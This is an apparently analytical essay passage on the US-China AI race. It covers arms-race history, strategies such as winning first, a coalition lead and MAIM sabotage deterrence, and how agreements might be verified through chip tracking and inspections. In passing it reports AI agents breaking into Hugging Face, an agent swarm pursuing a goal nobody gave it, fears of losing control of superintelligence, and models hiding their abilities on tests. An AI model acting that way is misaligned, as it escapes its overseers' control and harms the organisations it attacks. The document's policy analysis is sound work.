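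Nobody can show that firmness would have kept the peace, because Hitler wanted a war. But it might have stopped him in 1936, when his army was weak, or led to an earlier war, when Germany was less prepared. Either outcome would have been better than what happened.

### Whether arms races lead to war

Arms races that ended quietly are less famous than those that ended in war, so famous cases can't show how often arms races lead to war. Political scientists have therefore tried counting. In 1979 Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 that occurred during an arms race, 23 led to war, compared with only 3 of the other 71.

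Critics objected that Wallace had counted each pair of countries in the world wars separately, so a few huge wars supplied most of his cases. When Paul Diehl repeated the analysis in 1983 with different counting rules and a different measure of arming, only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war. Ten of the 13 wars in his data had no mutual build-up before them.

Both studies also have selection problems. Governments arm when they expect to fight, so that expectation could be causing both the arms race and the war. And a researcher who starts with disputes leaves out any rivals who avoided one because they feared each other's weapons, though these cases would count in favour of arming. In 2005, Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison addressed this omission by looking for arms races among long-standing rivals, whether or not they had a dispute. They still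 found that arms races made disputes and wars more likely. This is better evidence, but the expectation of war could still explain the result, because rivals may arm most when their quarrel is getting worse anyway.

Susan Sample found that the link between arming and war largely disappeared among major powers after 1945, perhaps because of nuclear weapons. This result is more relevant to the United States and China, but it comes from a short period with few great powers, and they came very close to war at least once.

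### Whether "arms race" is the right label

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre defines an arms race by abnormal growth in military spending, a test he credits to Wallace. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and arms-race growth at more than 10 per cent and sometimes as much as 25.

In the arms race before the First World War, German army spending grew by less than 4 per cent a year from 1904 to 1911, then by 11 per cent in 1912 and 50 per cent in 1913, according to Brose. By contrast, Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, or about 0.7 per cent of its budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put the share at roughly 1 per cent and called the rivalry an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to whichever armed forces learn to use AI well.

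One objection is that companies pay for most AI, so military budgets don't include most of the spending. Scharre answers that most of what the companies build is not weapons. That answer was stronger in 2021 than it is now, because AI agents from OpenAI have since broken into Hugging Face during a test. A general-purpose model that can do this has military uses, whoever paid for it.

Scharre thinks the competition carries risks, but prefers to call it a security dilemma. He points out that fear of French work on poison gas partly drove German interest in chemical weapons before their use in the First World War, and that both armies suffered from a weapon that gave neither much advantage. He also warns that armed forces that believe they are in a race could skip tests. His example, however, involves no foreign rival. Developers of the American V-22 Osprey aircraft ran only 33 of 103 planned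 tests of a dangerous airflow problem, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline for the skipped tests.

Other critics object to the word "race". Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that AI development has no finish line, unlike the race to the Moon. They think a country that fell behind would keep working and catch up unless the leader used its advantage to conquer or permanently disable it. They admit that self-improving AI might be an exception, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let the rival catch up even then.

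A looser definition of an arms race requires only that each side is building because of the other. The contest over chips fits this definition reasonably well, but the much larger commercial build-up fits it poorly, since most of that would probably continue even if the other country did not exist.

### How AI differs from battleships and missiles

Scharre compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which changed whole economies. A battleship is useful only for war or for threatening it, so the industrial revolution is in some ways a better precedent for AI than the naval race, though no more comforting. In 1790 China had about a third of the world's manufacturing output and Europe about a quarter. By 1900 Europe had 62 per cent and China 6, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 per cent of the world's land. A Chinese official who knows this history could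 fear falling behind in AI without believing in superintelligence.

The large civilian gains from AI also make the race harder to slow. Germany ran short of money for its battleships, but an AI industry may fund itself, so a rival cannot count on exhausting it. A government that agreed to hold back would give up medicines and economic growth as well as weapons. But both countries can enjoy those gains at once, which was never true of naval supremacy.

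Private companies were involved in earlier arms races too. Bönker describes how shipbuilders and their friends in politics and the press made it hard for either government to cut its navy. But the navy was the customer for those ships and could have stopped ordering them. AI companies have millions of other customers, so a government that wanted to stop would have to restrain the companies themselves. It might also have to deal with many developers. A 2020 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues counted 72 projects in 37 countries working towards AGI, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns, though only a few could afford to compete at the frontier today.

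AI capabilities are also harder to count than missiles. Once McNamara had good photographs, he could look for launchers, but AI has no comparable unit. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* warns that there are so many statistics that "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants". A politician who wanted to claim an AI gap could cite patents, electricity or test scores, and no single piece of evidence, such as a photograph, would refute him. In one respect, though, outsiders know more than they did in 1960. Anyone can download a DeepSeek model and test it, whereas nobody in Washington could try out a Soviet missile. The uncertainty is mostly about unreleased models.

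Rivals have long copied each other's weapons. In 1906, Britain introduced a far more powerful type of battleship with HMS Dreadnought, and Germany adopted the type that same year. The new ships made older battleships obsolete, including the kinds in which Britain had a large lead. Arbel and Tokson describe a similar case from September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later.

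Some technologies spread more slowly. The United States kept its lead in stealth aircraft for decades, as did the makers of the most advanced chipmaking machines, because these depend on factories and skills that a rival cannot quickly copy. AI depends both on methods, which leak easily, and on chips, which are hard to reproduce. A finished model is expensive to make, but it is a file that can be copied if stolen. Werner therefore thinks that protecting these files matters most for keeping the American lead, and doubts that companies can fully do it.

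The largest difference is that AI might escape its owner's control. Nuclear weapons can go off by accident, but they do not pursue goals or resist attempts to switch them off. In the nearest precedent, some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, but they calculated that it could not. Nobody can do an equivalent calculation for superintelligence, and experts disagree widely about the danger. If the danger is real, the winner of a race could suffer as badly as everyone else, which was not true of any of the four earlier contests. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind, much as some people in the Cold War said they would be "better dead than Red".

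### Which lessons survive

Historical precedents cannot settle whether fears of China are exaggerated. Ruhl notes that some arms races rested on accurate or even low estimates of the enemy, and nobody has established whether overestimates or underestimates are more common. People who already have a view of China can therefore choose a precedent that suits it, citing the missile gap if they think the fears are exaggerated or Munich if they think they are justified. In *Why policymakers should beware claims of new "arms races"*, Ruhl and Belfield borrow a more useful standard from the political scientist Charles Glaser, who asks whether a build-up suits a state's actual situation. A build-up can fail that test even against a truly hostile rival if it provokes a response that leaves the state less safe.

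In the 1930s, the British government overrated Germany's power while underrating its ambitions. Governments could easily make the same mistake about AI, because they can see a rival's new models more easily than its intentions. Germany's occupation of Prague in March 1939 changed British minds because a Germany with limited aims would not have done it. American and Chinese officials could decide in advance which actions would be similar evidence of each other's aims, instead of arguing about it afterwards. The analogy is weaker as support for the idea that every concession strengthens an aggressor. Selling chips may add to a rival's power, as ceding the Sudetenland added to Germany's, but sharing a method for keeping AI under control probably would not.

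The atomic and missile programmes both continued after the fears that had justified them were gone. AI companies and the officials who support them have similar reasons to continue, and they also have customers and investors to consider, so learning that China was not racing to superintelligence probably would not stop an American project. Anyone who justifies such a project by the Chinese threat should be able to say what news from China would be reason to end it.

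Moltke's reasoning in 1914 also applies to AI, whether or not AI is a weapon. Forecasts that AI will soon give one country a permanent advantage could lead its rival to reason the same way, even if the forecasts are wrong.

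## The case for keeping a lead over the rival

Many people who know that a race could provoke a war still want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, because they think falling behind would be more dangerous. Their case usually rests on four beliefs:

- The first country to build superintelligence will gain an advantage that lasts.
- That country will be able to control what it has built.
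- China would abuse such an advantage, or at least abuse it more than the United States would.
- No agreement could reliably stop China from pursuing it.

Someone who rejects all four may still want a lead for ordinary reasons, such as exports or military strength, but those reasons hardly justify taking large risks with safety. People who accept most of them still disagree about strategy. Some want to win outright, some want democracies to lead and then bargain, and some want each country to threaten to sabotage the other's attempt.

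### Winning first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a hedge fund, argued for winning the AI race in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He uses the 1991 Gulf War as his model. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition, whose weapons were 20 to 30 years more advanced, defeated it in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to do decades of military research in a few years, so a country that got it one to three years early could have a similar advantage. He thinks that country could even find a rival's nuclear submarines and build enough interceptors to stop its missiles.

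In 2024 he argued that China could still compete in AI, although many Americans thought chip controls had left it unable to. He reasoned that China could already make chips good enough for large AI systems and had added about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has in total. It could also steal methods or finished models from poorly guarded American laboratories.

Aschenbrenner admits he doesn't know what the Chinese Communist Party intends. He judges it by its record, including its detention of a million Uyghurs, its crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms and its threats against Taiwan. Past dictators had to worry about coups and rebellions, and he fears that robot soldiers and police who obeyed one man would end that worry permanently. His view is more than an adversary image because he offers evidence that others could dispute. But most of that evidence concerns people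 the party already rules or claims to rule, so it is weaker evidence of how the party would treat France or Brazil.

He also thinks a lead would make AI safer. The leader may need to pause, perhaps for six months, to make sure it can trust systems that are improving very fast. A leader with a two-year lead could do this and still be 18 months ahead, but one with a two-month lead would end up four months behind, so it probably wouldn't pause at all. The enmity model supports this argument, since a leader in that model can do more for safety when its lead is longer.

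Drexel reasons similarly about AI well short of superintelligence. He thinks China's weak safety culture is probably the greatest source of catastrophic risk, and that near-equality with an uncooperative China would lower standards in areas from autonomous weapons to genetic engineering. Persuading other countries to use American AI might therefore do more for safety than limited agreements with Beijing.

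Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". American and Soviet negotiators could cut nuclear arsenals in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of warheads, so cheating by building a few more would have gained little. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a government could cheat with one secret project and win. He would rather wait until the United States was clearly going to win, then offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits on dangerous AI.

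That offer is the weakest part of his plan. China would have to stop competing just as the United States was about to become strong enough to ignore its own promises. Aschenbrenner cites nuclear non-proliferation as a precedent, but the United States had little success when it bargained from the kind of lead he has in mind. In 1946, when only the Americans had the bomb, they proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which would have left it behind, and built its own bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed in 1968, after the Soviet Union had built thousands of warheads and helped draft the text.

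*Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the different objection that his story helps create the dangerous world he describes. It draws on Nathan Sears, who studied why governments failed to remove the existential threats of the twentieth century and blamed their habit of treating these as matters of national defence rather than as dangers to everyone. One essay can hardly create such a world by itself, but a government that adopted Aschenbrenner's reasoning could help to.

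### A coalition that leads and then bargains

Dario Amodei shares much of Aschenbrenner's opinion of China, but his strategy relies more on allies. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead by building AI quickly and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and eventually be better off accepting the same offer than competing.

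Chip controls are central to this strategy. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, concluded that they had become even more important after DeepSeek came close to American performance at lower cost in January 2025, though many people took DeepSeek's success to mean that the controls had failed. He expected the most powerful systems to need millions of chips, however efficient each model became. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee on behalf of Anthropic that, of the factors Washington could control, access to advanced chips and the tools for making them could do the most to help China catch up. Anthropic argues that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it.

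In January 2026 Amodei described China as the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI, and wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026)). By September he was also frightened by the speed of AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown a swarm of agents pursuing a goal that nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers.

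He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each AI company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Companies would keep training models but take long enough to make them safe. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei thinks American companies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him arguing that if they slowed more, Chinese projects would run risks that American companies are carefully preventing, and that even if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore also wants Washington to keep advanced chips from China and stop smuggling and unauthorised distillation, and wants the lead to be "as large as possible", according to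 NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* quotes his belief that these measures could widen the lead significantly over the next three to five years.

The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* puts the American lead in frontier models at two or three months, down from more than a year. If that is right, Amodei's rule would let American companies slow down by only that much, but he wants a year or two. The rest would have to come from a wider lead or from Chinese restraint. He expects his measures to take several years to widen the lead, but he fears a disaster within a year, so they might come too late for the danger that worries him most.

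The American position may be better than this arithmetic suggests. American companies could be further ahead with models they haven't released. And if Chinese companies learn a good deal from American models, they would also slow down when the Americans released less, so a pause might shrink the lead by less than the length of the pause. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, is optimistic about doing both, but adds that Washington must get serious about securing Chinese restraint in return.

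Amodei's other measures make that restraint harder to get. China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). In the same report, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to computing power.

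During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union for decades, and the United States still negotiated limits on nuclear weapons with the Soviets. This is only a partial precedent, because those limits left the two sides roughly equal, whereas Amodei would in effect be asking China to slow down while it fell further behind.

Washington might also fail to widen the lead. NDTV reports that China can retaliate by restricting rare earths, which go into precision-guided missiles and drones, and that American data centres depend on Chinese components. China has narrowed the gap despite the chip controls, though it might have done so faster without them.

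Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks "a lead in AI" is too vague to justify so much. A Chinese model that beat American ones on a test would not by itself give China drones, which also require factories, minerals and trained units. The advantage might also disappear with the next American release. He wants people who warn of a Chinese lead to say which capability they mean and what China could do with it.

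He also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI would obey Beijing. This isn't quite fair, because the passage he quotes covers both possibilities. A better criticism is that Amodei assumes American companies will handle those risks more carefully than Chinese ones, even though American agents had broken into other organisations only weeks earlier.

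### Threatening sabotage

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both hope that China will eventually accept an American lead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang assume that neither country would let the other reach superintelligence alone. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. The three oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, because China would notice it and try to stop it.

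They want to turn this danger into a form of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither superpower could attack the other without bringing about its own ruin. MAIM would work in three steps:

1. **Detection:** Each government uses spies, hackers and satellites to look for signs that its rival is trying to reach superintelligence alone.
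2. **Threat:** It makes clear in advance that it will disable any such project.
3. **Response:** If the rival goes ahead, it begins with covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run. If that fails, it moves on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to physical attacks.

If threats to wreck a rival's project are credible, nobody has to carry them out, because the project isn't worth starting. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to explain what would provoke them to attack, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. All three also want the United States to compete hard in chips and military AI. They still favour an American advantage, but not a monopoly on superintelligence.

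Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) has an advantage over Aschenbrenner's strategy because it doesn't depend on the United States controlling superintelligence and using it well. Under MAIM, each country would have a reason to stop the other, whether it feared conquest or an AI that nobody controlled, and neither government would need to trust the other.

But nuclear deterrence is an imperfect model for MAIM. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which everyone would notice. Under MAIM, a government would have to strike first, based on its best guess about what the rival's computers were doing. A company could gradually hand its research over to AI in data centres that also serve ordinary customers, so there might be no clear moment when it began a bid for superintelligence.

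Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, analysts at the research organisation RAND, were among those who doubted in 2025 that such a balance would be stable. It could break down in several ways. A government would be tempted to attack before it was certain, because it might otherwise wait too long. A government that feared sabotage would hide and scatter its data centres, which would leave its rival less sure of what it was doing and more nervous. And if copies of the model survived elsewhere, an attack might start a war and gain only a few months.

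Defenders of MAIM can reply that the two countries will sabotage each other's projects whether or not anyone recommends it, so they should agree on what would provoke sabotage. That is a good reason to talk about limits beforehand, but it doesn't show that threats of sabotage would prevent a race.

### Whether racing defeats itself

Aschenbrenner acknowledges in a footnote that governments would have a big incentive to disable each other's superintelligence projects before anyone pulled irreversibly ahead. For Katzke and Futerman, this is one reason the case for racing defeats itself. If superintelligence would be decisive, a nuclear power that sees its rival about to build it has reason to attack while it still can.

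They see only three ways to race without much risk of this. A country's rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then they would have no reason to race for it. The country might keep its project secret, but a project of this size is probably too big to hide. Or its rivals might expect to win, but only if the race were close, and then the country could lose.

Katzke and Futerman imagine a government using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited. They add that Americans who call for military superiority through AI give Chinese and Russian leaders good reason to worry.

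A race could also make an ordinary crisis more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues warn that faster, more automated weapons would leave leaders less time to decide. A weaker nuclear power that was losing ground might even let AI make launch decisions. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this.

Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND consider a preventive attack unlikely. A government would have to believe that its rival's AI was about to transform the balance of power, that an attack would do more than delay it, and that the resulting war would be bearable. Governments have rarely been so sure; in the early 1960s, the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme but decided against it, although China was far weaker then.

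The disagreement is over how likely Chinese leaders think an American project is to lead to American domination, and a rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose they value domination at −100 and a limited war at −20. If they see a 50 per cent chance of domination, waiting has an expected value of −50. An attack with a 60 per cent chance of success has an expected value of −40, with −20 from the war and −20 from the remaining risk of domination, so they attack. If they see only a 20 per cent chance of domination, the expected value is −20 for waiting and −28 for attacking, so they wait.

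Katzke and Futerman's argument therefore assumes that governments firmly believe superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, while real governments are unsure. This doubt also somewhat weakens their opponents' case, because Chinese leaders who doubt that superintelligence would be decisive have less reason to race for it. But a government might well spend money on data centres because of a possibility that would not justify a war. Both countries could then race for years without an attack. An attack would become more likely as the technology improved, because leaders who had held back out of uncertainty would become more certain.

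A lead that gives a country enough time to make its AI safe could also frighten its rival into attacking. Aschenbrenner wants a long lead because it gives the leader time to be careful. Bauschard points out that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it is running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if it thought American companies were close to AGI. Advocates of a lead have to show that the extra safety is worth this risk, or find a way to reassure the rival.

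Katzke and Futerman's other objections don't depend on how China reacts. A longer lead might reduce the danger of losing control of a superintelligence, but it would do nothing to stop a few people in the United States from gaining too much power. Katzke and Futerman don't oppose an American advantage in technology generally, so someone could accept everything they say about a race to superintelligence and still support chip controls.

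In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of the race could completely dominate the loser. If they are right, a country would gain less by winning than advocates of racing suppose, while the race would still increase the danger of nuclear war and leave researchers less able to make AI safe. They think cooperation, perhaps combined with carefully designed deterrence, could secure most of the benefits at much lower risk.

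Advocates of racing have to answer both papers. A more decisive superintelligence would give the rival more reason to attack, while a less decisive one would leave less to win. Advocates might reply that even a limited advantage could be worth a great deal, for instance if it let China take Taiwan. They might also doubt that Beijing would keep an agreement, which would count against both papers' recommendation to cooperate instead of racing.

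### Facts and values

Most of these disputes are about facts, many of which are still unknown. Engineers may find out how well they can control more capable systems, and intelligence agencies may find out whether China has a superintelligence project. Governments may learn whether an early lead keeps growing only after one country has it. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AI could help governments monitor agreements and make binding commitments, so even if no agreement could bind China now, one might later.

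Values also affect how much worse a Chinese-led future would be than an American-led one. Aschenbrenner says he fears dictators not just because "our values are better", but because he doesn't know which values are right and so trusts societies that can experiment, compete and correct their mistakes. Someone can share this ideal and still doubt that an American victory would protect it. A decisive lead would end serious competition between states, and whoever ran the winning project would have enormous power at home.

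Some leaders of American AI companies have the same worry. Axios reports that Amodei named AI companies as the next danger after authoritarian governments. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Sam Altman fears one person or company having too much power. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a reply to Amodei, lists things he expects AI to make possible, including addictive propaganda and swarms of armed drones that decide whom to kill. An American government could use these too. Whether courts and elections would stop it is a factual question, but deciding how much of this risk to accept in order to avoid Chinese rule depends on one's values.

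People also disagree about how bad Chinese domination would be compared with extinction. The government in Katzke and Futerman's example builds superintelligence despite a 10 per cent risk of losing control, because it thinks a 20 per cent risk of a Chinese victory is worse. With the same views of China's plans and the technology, it should hold back if it considered a Chinese victory terrible but less than half as bad as extinction, perhaps because survivors can hope for a better government later.

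## How states that distrust each other can make agreements

Many people who want the United States to win the AI race doubt that China would keep an agreement to slow it. The United States had the same doubt about the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War, yet the two countries signed treaties on nuclear tests, missiles and biological weapons. Some of these treaties worked and others failed, for reasons that had little to do with how friendly the two countries were. An agreement between rivals can last if each side would rather both comply than neither, and if each can detect cheating early enough to respond.

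Inspections can expose cheating, but they can't create a shared interest. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* points out that a government which expects its lead in AI to become permanent has no reason to let its rival monitor it. If both governments fear losing control of superintelligence, they do share an interest, and Katzke and Futerman think they could avoid a race by checking on each other.

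### Signals that an aggressor would not send

The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied how a peaceful state can convince a suspicious rival that it is peaceful. Because an aggressive state can also claim to be peaceful, the peaceful state has to do something that an aggressive state would not do. An expensive gesture is not enough if an aggressive state would make it too.

Suppose two governments are in a race that gives each a payoff of 2. If its rival relaxes, a peaceful government will relax too and get 4, while an aggressive one will exploit the rival and get 5. Being trusted therefore adds 2 to the peaceful government's payoff and 3 to the aggressive one's. If a gesture that wins trust lowers either government's payoff by 2.5, only the aggressive one will make it. But withdrawing tanks from a border might lower a peaceful government's payoff by 1 and lower the payoff of a government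 planning an invasion by 4, so only the peaceful one would do it.

In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 men and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A surprise attack on West Germany would have needed those divisions, so Western governments had good reason to take the news seriously. Kydd thinks steps like this did much to end the Cold War. Such a step has to be large enough that an aggressor wouldn't copy it to gain more later, but small enough that a peaceful government would dare to take it.

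Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, published a plan in 1962 for rivals who could not reach even a first agreement. One side would announce a series of small conciliatory steps, carry them out on schedule, and invite but not require the other side to respond. The other side should be able to check each step, and no step should leave the first side unable to defend itself. If the rival responded in kind, the steps would grow. If it took advantage, the first side would resist firmly and then go back to the plan. Osgood wanted a series of steps because a very suspicious rival may need to see many friendly acts before it changes its mind.

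John F. Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others did not. Soviet newspapers printed his speech, and less than two months later the two countries signed a test ban. However, they had been negotiating for years, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, so Kennedy's announcement may not have been the main cause. Gorbachev's later attempt failed. He stopped all Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and waited a year and a half, but Ronald Reagan's government called this propaganda and continued testing.

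Osgood's plan would be hard to apply to AI because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a laboratory has paused its training.

### Promising not to use a decisive lead

Patell and Guest consider a harder problem, which is how the United States could convince China that it would not use a decisive lead to destroy China's independence. They distinguish four kinds of cost that could make such a promise believable:

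- **Tied hands:** the state pays only if it breaks its promise, for example by losing its reputation.
- **Sunk costs:** the state pays now, whatever it does later.
- **Instalment costs:** the state keeps paying in the future, whatever it does, as when it maintains a base abroad.
- **Reducible costs:** the state pays now but gets something back if it keeps its promise, as with a deposit.

Sunk and instalment costs work badly here for the reason Kydd's problem illustrates. An aggressive America would gain more than a peaceful one from being left alone until it was dominant, so it would willingly accept those costs. Concern for its reputation may not restrain it either. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and a dominant country might not care what other governments thought.

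Patell and Guest name two problems that affect all such signals. The power shift problem is that a cost that looks large today becomes trivial to a country once AI has made it far richer and stronger. The type shift problem is that a government's aims may change, which no assurance between Trump and Xi can rule out.

A deposit might partly make up for the lack of trust. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them over the internet. If it attacked a rival, the host country could destroy the chips. But nobody knows how many chips would be enough, and a dominant United States might take them back by force, although it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

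Patell and Guest also discuss what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would remove the option of attacking altogether. For instance, American AI systems might be unable to design decisive weapons, or might refuse to. Engineers can't yet make a model refuse reliably. China would also need to know that the United States had no secret second model, and that the first wouldn't help build a successor without the same limits. A method for locking in an AI's aims across many generations would itself be dangerous, because it could lock in the wrong ones.

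Some of their suggestions are more ordinary. Congress could require presidents to consult it before a first strike, and could supervise secret weapons programmes more closely. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Even these steps could backfire, because a new rule about AI-designed weapons might suggest that they were coming.

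If a state doubts that the technology will give its rival a decisive lead, the rival's promise doesn't have to be as convincing. Suppose again that China would attack if it saw more than a 20 per cent chance of being overpowered, but that it saw only a 50 per cent chance that a decisive lead was possible and, if it was, a 50 per cent chance that America would get it. The danger would then be a quarter of what it would be if America were certain to get the lead, so China would wait unless it thought America more than 80 per cent likely to abuse that lead. Several weak signals together might then be enough to persuade China to wait.

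### Finding the chips and the data centres

States can verify that a rival is keeping an agreement without guessing its intentions. Most proposals for verifying AI agreements rely on chips, because chips are physical objects and large models need thousands of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the number of calculations used to train a model and tracks chips to enforce the limit.

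According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors would have to confirm that a country trained its declared models as it claimed, and that those models have the properties it claims, such as a low score on a test of dangerous skills. They would also have to confirm that known data centres did no undeclared work and that the country had no large hidden data centres.

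Tracking new chips looks feasible because so few companies can make them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the special memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines.

Existing chips are harder to account for. Researchers at Epoch AI, which collects data on the industry, traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest.

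*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to check where a chip is. Trusted servers in known places send the chip a message and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Governments do not yet use this method to enforce export controls, but using it for that would be a useful trial for a later treaty.

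Satellites can find large data centres. A centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones. A hundred H100s fit in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. But if a government hides its chips, outsiders can't rule out a secret site with 10,000 or even 100,000 of them.

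How much this matters depends on the limit. The strict limits in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare range from 10²⁴ calculations for a training run to 10²⁷, a thousand times as many. An H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second. A hidden site with 10,000 of them, running at 40 per cent of that speed, would pass the lower limit in about three days and the higher one in about eight years. Satellites could therefore help a good deal in enforcing a high limit but very little in enforcing a low one.

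### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what those chips are used for. Baker and colleagues propose six methods that are largely independent of each other:

| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record their own work for confidential analysis | A government may not trust the chip's maker, and older chips may need replacing |
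| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Meters measure power use, for example, and trusted computers rerun parts of the declared work | Both sides need a separate group of computers they can trust |
| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations confidentially | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
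| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| Spying | Each government uses its own agents, hackers and intercepts | Other governments can't easily confirm what it finds |

Whistleblower programmes, interviews and spying need little new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that, until researchers make much more progress, a determined government could get round the technical methods.

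Some of that research has begun. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to an AI chip's power supply and recorded the current while the chip did permitted work. A program that had learned only this normal pattern then detected nearly all the training he tried to hide. But the method can fail without warning if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors record the normal pattern. Kimpson tested only one chip and a small model, whereas a real inspection would cover thousands of chips. Network taps are at an earlier stage, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers only a schematic design for one.

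*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Until then, they could send inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable now, though it takes a lot of labour and can't monitor a site continuously. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that such access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that China and the United States put auditors inside each other's laboratories. The auditors could examine the recordings that most AI companies already make of their employees' screens and keystrokes.

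Testing the models themselves is less reliable. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligence, says that measuring what frontier models can do remains difficult. A model may do badly on a test because the testers asked the wrong questions or because it is hiding its abilities. Companies' own reports do not solve this problem, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that they do not replace outside oversight.

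### What inspectors might learn by accident

The verification methods that are ready now are also the most intrusive. An inspector who sees enough to confirm that a country is complying may also see enough to help attack it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom War on the Rocks cites, say this is why arms control is rare.

The same AI data centre may serve shoppers, scientists and intelligence agencies. An inspector checking its training runs could learn how quickly a country can gather computing power, where its shortages are, which buildings support its intelligence agencies, and how a company organises its most valuable work. A rival could also store records that seem harmless and analyse them years later with better AI. Advances in AI therefore make inspections more dangerous to accept, even though they also make cheating easier to detect.

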